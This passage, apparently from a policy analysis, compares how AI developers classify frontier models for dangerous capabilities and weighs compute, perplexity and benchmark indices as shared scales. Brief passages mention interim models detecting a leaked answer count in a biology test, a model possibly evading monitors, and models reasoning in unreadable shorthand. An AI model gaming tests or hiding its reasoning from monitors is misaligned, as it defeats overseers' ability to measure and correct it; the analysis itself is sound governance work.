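An overall level would therefore have made these models look comparable without making them so. Their ranking would have depended largely on which domains each company listed, and a reader who saw only "Level 3" and "Level 2" could not have known that. The domain profiles don't rank the models either, but they show where the lists differ and support a limited conclusion: both developers think their model might help a novice with a known weapon, and neither thinks its model has reached its threshold for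 novel weapons.

A common label can mislead even within a single row, as it would for misalignment. Anthropic's "low" refers to its assessment of the risk of catastrophe with protections in place. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the basis for Opus 5.5's rating, claims that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. OpenAI's High and Critical describe what a model can do before safeguards, so putting them on the same scale as "low" would mix capability with residual risk.

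### A "medium" from 2024

Developers change their scales, which makes it harder to compare even one developer's models over time. METR notes that in 2024 OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini medium for biology because they could help experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no medium level, and neither High nor Critical covers that ability, because High concerns help for novices and Critical mainly concerns novel threats.

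OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1-preview and "High" rating for Astra describe help for different people, so they are not consecutive steps on the same scale. Translating the old label as "below High" is accurate but loses information, because it groups o1-preview with deep research, a later product that OpenAI described, before mitigations, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. The closest surviving equivalent of OpenAI's 2024 "medium" is Microsoft's medium rating, which applies to a model that gives a PhD-level expert some assistance in developing a known threat.

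### Changes in the model and changes in the scale

When a new model gets a different result from an old one, part of the difference may come from the test. The two parts can be separated by running the old model on the new test:

total change = (new model on new test − old model on new test) + (old model on new test − old model on old test).

The difference between an old model's classification and a new one's can reflect both a change in the model and a change in the scale. Suppose an old model scored 50 on last year's test and a new one scores 70 on this year's. If the old model scores 58 on this year's test, then 12 of the 20 points come from the model and 8 from the scale. Levels such as High can't be subtracted, but the developer can still apply the new wording to the old model and see whether its level changes.

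There is little doubt that OpenAI's move from High for Sol to Critical for Astra in cyberattack reflects a more capable model. OpenAI rated both under the same version of its framework, so the threshold hadn't moved. The two ratings rest on different evidence, because OpenAI had retired the tests behind Sol's High rating after models started to get nearly everything right, but it ran both models on the new tests. On reverse-engineering software without its source code, Sol solved 69 per cent of the challenges in up to four attempts and Astra solved 99 per cent. On 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, Sol succeeded at one and Astra at ten.

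When OpenAI assessed Astra, it was replacing two of its three biology tests for the Critical threshold. It reported the two old tests one last time, so their results can be compared with those of the new ones. The table gives the higher score where OpenAI tested more than one version of Astra. It omits one new test because the system card's text gives no score for Sol.

| Test for Critical biological capability | Status | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative level |
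|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how well variants of a harmless virus assemble | Kept | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein | New | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which cells a virus can enter | New | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Picking out proteins that bind to a target | Retiring | 7.6% | 0.0% | 30% |
| Designing DNA that binds certain proteins | Retiring | 13.7% | 11.3% | 90% |

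Astra looks slightly worse than Sol on the retiring tests and slightly better on the new ones. Both models are below every indicative level, so the classification is the same on either set. But someone following the scores from one system card to the next could see progress that came from the choice of tests. OpenAI had good reasons to change the tests. In the protein-binding test, for example, the name of a setting revealed how many answers were correct, and some interim versions of the model detected this.

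Test scores can also change between models without a change in capability. Astra refused more biological questions than its predecessors, so its scores rose sharply on some tests when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI attributes most of this rise to safety training, so the higher scores are not good evidence of greater biological skill.

### Anthropic's changes of wording

Anthropic says it revised its novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold, replacing world-leading specialists, is higher than the old one, assisting an expert team, so a model with the same abilities could have met the old threshold but not the new one.

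Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because the model's failures limit its ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. That reason is directly relevant to the new wording but hardly relevant to the old, since a model can assist a team of experts without substituting for any of them. The finding for Opus 5.5 can fairly be compared with the one for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic assessed in July under the same wording. Comparing it with any finding from before the change requires judging how the older model would have fared under the new wording, or Opus 5.5 under the old.

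Google DeepMind appears to have moved its threshold the other way. In the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 compilation, Google's biological threshold concerned a low-resourced actor causing a mass casualty event. Version 3.0 of Google's framework, as METR quotes it, covers actors with low to medium resources and measures harm against a baseline without generative AI. A model useful only to moderately resourced groups could therefore have crossed the later threshold but not the earlier one. If each company had tested an unchanged model before and after its revision, Anthropic might have reported less danger the second time and Google more.

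The AI research threshold has moved further than either. In February 2026 Anthropic could rule out AI R&D-4 for Opus 4.6 only with difficulty. In September it found that Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, was far from being able to substitute for its research staff. Both models were "below the threshold", but the later finding sounds more confident, most likely because Anthropic now compares the model with its whole research staff instead of an entry-level employee. Anthropic discloses such changes, and its August Risk Report has separate entries on the updated thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. Readers need to check those entries before comparing two findings.

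A rating can also change when neither the model nor the wording has. In July Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low". By September it was using "low" for its new models, and it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The change is better read as Anthropic becoming less sure of its earlier judgement than as alignment getting worse, since Opus 5.5 had the best results of any Claude model on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour. A developer could make this clear by rating the older model again at the same time, which would show both models at "low".

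### Two studies of the frameworks

The December 2025 edition of METR's survey of common elements compares the frameworks by checking which of nine features each one has and quoting the relevant passages side by side. All twelve frameworks include protections for deployment, and eleven include security for the model weights. By a count of METR's list of threat models, eleven frameworks cover biological weapons in some form, ten clearly cover cyberattack and six cover AI research automation. These differences in coverage limit comparison, because even if the thresholds matched, half of the companies would have no finding on AI research automation to compare.

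A shared heading doesn't mean the findings match, and METR doesn't claim it does. Its list includes cyber operations among the threats covered by version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, although that version set no cyber threshold. METR's side-by-side quotations are more useful than its counts for comparing classifications, because they show who the attacker is and what the model has to do. METR found commitments to draw out a model's full ability in only seven of the twelve frameworks. If one company tries hard to bring out a dangerous capability and another only asks the model a few plain questions, a result of "below the threshold" means less at the second company, even if both use identical wording.

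*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also from December 2025, goes further by grading twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Its six authors, who worked at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, published a quotation and their reasoning for each score. The overall scores run from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. They also calculated a "peer ceiling": a company that adopted the best practice found in any framework on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

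| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The last row matters most for comparing classifications because it covers how much risk a company accepts and how it turns that into measurable thresholds. It has the lowest ceiling of the four rows. Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but copying would help them much less in defining levels. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it will accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

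The grades compare companies' commitments, so Anthropic's 34 per cent does not show whether Opus 5.5 is safer than Astra. The paper acknowledges that a company's practice may differ from its documents, that the assessment covered whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. The method is also somewhat circular, since the criteria come from a risk-management framework that Siméon Campos, a co-author, had proposed with others. A company that manages risk well by another method could score badly. The overall percentage is a weighted sum, so good governance can offset vague thresholds, a weakness that weighted sums also have when applied to models.

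The study is more informative about change over time. It found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. If a company doesn't publish a change log, outsiders can't easily tell whether it weakened a commitment or adapted it for good reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish change logs, which make it possible to trace the wording changes described above.

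### What a common scale would need

A common scale for each domain would start with thresholds that several developers define in the same words, including the same baseline. The scale would also need separate labels for "below the threshold" and "not assessed". Without them, readers could mistake Opus 5.5's empty cell in cyberattack for a reassuring result. Another label could mark precautionary findings, such as Astra's in biology.

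Thresholds for the pace of AI research don't fit a shared scale, because they partly reflect the company's own research progress as well as the model's abilities. Developers could share a threshold for what a model can do on a fixed set of research tasks, and each could report separately how much its own progress had accelerated.

Developers might interpret identical wording differently, so they would have to calibrate their judgements. They could all classify the same reference models, preferably ones with public weights that anybody can run. If each company rated eight models in five domains, each pair of companies would have 40 ratings in common, enough for a rough estimate of their agreement using Cohen's kappa. However, public-weight models tend to be less capable than the best private ones, so agreement about them might not extend to a threshold like Critical, where agreement matters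 most.

Testers who work with several companies could cover that upper range. The UK AI Security Institute has tested both Mythos Preview and Astra, and could apply the same scoring rules, number of attempts and time limits to each. It would need similar access to both, because comparing a short test of one model with a long test of another would bring back the differences in testing that a shared tester is meant to remove. The institute had limited time with Astra and could not complete its agent-based tests of how well monitors would catch the model, so it could not say whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

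When developers have to change a threshold, they could report findings for at least one model under both the old and new wording. This would take little extra work where the tests stay the same, and it would have shown directly whether Opus 5.5 was below the old novel-weapons threshold as well as the new one.

Regulation doesn't yet supply a common scale, since even the EU's Code of Practice leaves each company to define its own tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead them to weaken their standards together. A shared scale could add to this problem, because these companies could more easily justify releasing a Critical model with lighter protections if everyone could see that a rival had done so. A scale that also set minimum protections for each level would make that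 harder.

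## Using a single measure of general capability

A developer or regulator can also assign a model one level by measuring its general capability, without testing it for specific dangers. The measure could be the computing power used to train the model, how well it predicts text, or its combined score on many benchmarks. With a single number, they can rank any two models and don't need a rule for combining domains. The ranking helps with safety only to the extent that danger rises with general capability.

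### Training compute in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers that make up the model's weights. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵.

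Only the second model would exceed the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The thresholds in California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act are ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Anthropic's chief executive.

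Compute is a consistent measure, since two assessors with the same records should reach nearly the same total. Developers can also estimate it before training starts. But the total doesn't depend on what the model learns, so training a model on virology text takes as much compute as training it on the same number of tokens of recipes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts compute as a proxy because more compute has so far been associated with more capable models. It warns that a compute threshold can miss smaller models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones, and recommends using it as a first filter at most.

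A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Hot Air puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁵ now covers models with about a hundredth of the leaders' compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later. Covering only the leading models therefore requires raising the threshold over time, while catching a particular dangerous ability requires lowering it.

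Anthropic tried to address both problems in a legislative proposal of June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Lawmakers would review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. Hot Air objects that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models at 10²⁵ operations, far below the real frontier. Under the June proposal, at least, the financial test would exempt a small company that crossed the compute threshold.

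Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that updating the criteria would be easy. They also point out that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around its models and the computing power used to run them, neither of which counts as training compute. They propose regulating large AI developers as companies, which avoids classifying individual models to decide who has duties.

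### How the EU joins the two methods

The EU classifies the whole model first and then classifies it by risk domain. Under the AI Act, developers of models classed as having systemic risk must assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which calls for separate tiers for each systemic risk.

Suppose Model A took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. It belongs to the same legal class as every other model with systemic risk, regardless of its skill in biology. Following the Code, its developer might then place it in tier 3 for CBRN weapons, tier 2 for cyber offence and tier 1 for loss of control. Because the developer defines these tiers itself, they have the same comparability problems as company frameworks, even though the compute threshold is the same for everyone.

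If a harmless model exceeds the compute threshold in the first step, its developer does some unnecessary work and finds that the model is in the lowest tiers. But the second step can't correct for a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, because nobody has to define tiers for it unless the Commission intervenes.

Anthropic's June proposal (2026) has a similar structure. Covered developers would test their models for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency.

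### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that for four tokens in a row these probabilities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss, is the average of their negative logarithms:

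−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.4) / 4 = 3.22 / 4 = 0.80.

The model's perplexity was e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means its average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a log-perplexity of 0.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published scores for OpenAI's models in OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. The table gives the figures he discusses. The third column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

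| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| An unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, mostly draw out existing abilities. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, but OpenAI has been able to track perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, throughout. He expects perplexity to stay informative however much of AI research becomes automated.

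This approach partly addresses dangers that nobody has listed. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit at 0.70 would stop development before these abilities appeared, if he is right about the range.

The weakness of a single score is that it doesn't show which abilities to prepare for. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would emerge at which score. Safety staff could learn from a score of 0.70 that they should look for new abilities, but not whether to hire virologists or network engineers.

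### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on successive capability thresholds and pass each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted developers to use it alongside other evaluations.

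The condition for passing the first threshold would concern monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI chose monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Pachocki had suggested, as a possible milestone, a successor to the current method of reading models' written reasoning.

A general measure is better suited to setting monitoring requirements than to choosing a biology filter, because monitoring has to work whatever a model is doing. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, whereas most tests of dangerous abilities need a model that can already follow instructions. However, perplexity doesn't show whether people can monitor a model. Two models could both score 0.72, one reasoning in plain English and the other in a shorthand that nobody can read. The score could determine when a developer has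 to demonstrate monitorability, but the demonstration would need separate tests.

OpenAI has proposed a unit of measurement but has not yet set any levels. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose a value for the first limit, say who would check compliance, or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

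### Scores from different developers

Pachocki acknowledges that developers test on different data and train on different mixtures of it. OpenAI's published figures measure how well models predict its internal codebase, which other companies can't normally use. Pachocki also calls code a poor proxy for the general capabilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

Tokens cause a second problem because developers divide text into them differently. Suppose that two models predict a document equally well, but one company's tokens average four bytes of text and the other's average five. The first model might have a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. The difference disappears if both companies report bits per byte, which is

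log-perplexity / (ln 2 × bytes per token).

The formula gives 0.80 / (0.693 × 4) = 0.29 for the first model and 1.00 / (0.693 × 5) = 0.29 for the second. Without the conversion, a limit of 0.90 per token would stop the first company and let the second continue.

With permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying that the numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suleyman thought other companies might need to switch to bits per byte and agree on new test data.

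If developers train on the data in a shared test set, their models can predict it from memory and score too well. Keeping the data secret to prevent this requires someone outside the companies to hold it and run the test on each company's unreleased base models.

### Reasoning and the unknown floor

Pachocki's most serious concession is that perplexity doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining. A model that reasons step by step before answering can do far more than the same base model answering immediately, but its perplexity is unchanged.

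According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and the move to reasoning models. During that period, OpenAI rated o1-preview medium for biology and then treated ChatGPT Agent as High. A shared limit on perplexity alone would probably have missed most of the change that led to those ratings.

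Using perplexity as a limit could widen the gap. A company whose base model was approaching a limit of 0.70 could stop pretraining at 0.71 and spend the money it saved on reinforcement learning. It would comply with the limit, but its finished model could be more capable than a rival's at 0.69. OpenAI's plan to use other evaluations as well could prevent this if their results can be grounds for stopping development even when a model's perplexity is within the limit.

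Equal changes in perplexity may not mean equal changes in ability. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so no model can reach 0, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's data is 0.60. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error (0.08 out of 0.39), while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half (0.08 out of 0.16). Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If limits were set at regular intervals, such as 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, each step could therefore allow a larger increase in capability than the last.

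He also concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a related objection from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. A model can assign a high probability to a common falsehood because people often write it.

### Benchmark indices

A benchmark index avoids the problem with reasoning because it measures the finished model. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of which METR used to judge the pace of Anthropic's progress. An index of this kind can place models on one scale even if they took different tests, by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. In its simplest form,

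expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A model with an ability of 2 should score 73 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1, and 27 per cent on one with a difficulty of 3. A statistician can work backwards from the actual scores to find the abilities and difficulties that fit them best.

Outsiders can calculate an index from published results without access to a base model. But the score depends on which benchmarks they include, and a model that refuses dangerous questions may score below its real ability. The scale also has no natural cutoffs between levels, so someone would have to choose them based on how models with different scores did on tests of dangerous abilities.

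Like an average across domains, an index lets strength in one area offset weakness in another. Suppose Models J and K have the same index score, which predicts 50 per cent on both a biology test and a hacking test. Model J scores 80 per cent on biology and 20 per cent on hacking, and Model K scores the reverse. The index treats these deviations as noise, though they matter most for judging how dangerous each model is.

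Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, ranks 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index, one of several rankings of general capability. A level defined by that index would probably include both models. But Astra was Critical in cybersecurity because it could break into hardened systems, and a reader can't tell from a 0.6-point gap whether Kimi K3.1 Pro can do the same.

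### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on the same day that Altman and Brockman published their proposals. It outlines legislation with five principles but does not offer a single measure comparable to perplexity. The principles imply several units of classification.

| Principle | What brings it into effect | Unit implied |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Starting to train, use internally or release a new frontier model | Whole model |
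| Testing and auditing | Risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security | Risk domain |
| Embedded evaluators | Being a frontier AI company | Company |
| Waiting period | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" | General capability, compared with earlier models |
| Pacing | Reaching a capability level without matching safety and security | Capability, by domain or in general |

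The testing principle comes closest to existing company frameworks. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk. One severe finding could presumably be enough, so an agency might apply something like the highest-domain rule without giving the model a level.

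Under the proposed waiting period, developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Defining "significantly" requires a measure of overall progress, and the choice of measure could change which models have to wait. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 would hardly count as significant by perplexity, but very likely would on a benchmark index.

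Anthropic is already trying a temporary restriction based on general capability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If a new model raises the frontier of performance, the company won't use it for research aimed at making the next generation more capable until 14 days after training. During that period, it can use the model for safety and security work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The rule addresses the danger of AI research automation, but general capability triggers it, so it could miss a model with ordinary overall scores that was unusually good at designing training methods.

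The pacing principle is the nearest equivalent to OpenAI's proposal. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei prefers blocking individual models to capping compute, and an agency would set capability thresholds and the corresponding safety requirements. The agency could set those thresholds for each domain, for general capability, or for both. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named a concrete alternative to perplexity.

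Anthropic's proposals over six months used different measures for different questions. In June it used compute and money to decide whom the law should cover. In October a confidential draft bill would have allowed the government to block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. That threshold concerned harm, whereas the pacing principle in November concerned capability. A highly capable model with strong safeguards might threaten little harm, so it could cross a capability threshold without crossing the one in the draft bill.

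### When general capability tracks danger

General capability is most likely to track danger across successive models that one developer trains in similar ways. If each new model learns from a larger and broader collection of text, its knowledge of viruses and its skill at finding software flaws will probably improve along with everything else. OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. Pachocki reports that transformative abilities in both cybersecurity and mathematics emerged once log-perplexity fell below 0.8.

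That evidence is weaker than it looks because almost everything about AI models has improved over time. thezvi accepts that perplexity and capability are correlated in practice, but asks how much of the correlation comes from this shared trend. A stronger test would compare models from the same year with different perplexity scores, or models with the same score but different training data.

Filtering the training data can make a model less dangerous with little change in its measured general capability. Suppose a developer removes detailed virology from the training text, and virology makes up 0.1 per cent of the test text. If log-perplexity on that portion doubles from 0.8 to 1.6, the average over the whole test rises only from 0.8000 to 0.8008. The model has become much worse at virology, but its published score, rounded to two decimal places, is the same. On a test set that contains only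 code, the score might not change at all. But filtering may not remove the danger entirely, because a capable model could still use papers that it finds online or that a user supplies.

A single measure of general capability can understate the risk from specialised training. A developer could train a model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens of biological data using about 4 × 10²² operations, less than a two-hundredth of the EU's compute threshold. Such a model might be poor at conversation and programming but useful for designing a pathogen, and it might not count as a general-purpose model under the AI Act. A developer could also train a strong general model further on hacking exercises, which might make it much more dangerous in that domain while adding little to its total compute or its score on a broad index.

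The same model can also be more or less dangerous depending on how it is run. Astra's attack on a browser took more than a day, with helper agents available. Running the same weights once, for a minute, would be much less dangerous. Perplexity and training compute are identical in both cases, and a benchmark index reflects only the conditions under which the testers ran the model.

Even a strong correlation leaves many models misclassified. Suppose that general and biological capability are normally distributed across models with a correlation of 0.9, and that the biological threshold is one standard deviation above average. About 16 per cent of models are over the threshold. Among models whose general capability is exactly one standard deviation above average, 41 per cent are over it, as are 10 per cent of those half a standard deviation above average.

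A regulator that used general capability to decide which models to test would therefore have to set a low cut-off. It would have to put the cut-off at about the average to ensure that no exempted model had more than a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the biological threshold. Half of all models would then need biological testing, roughly three times as many as actually exceed the threshold.
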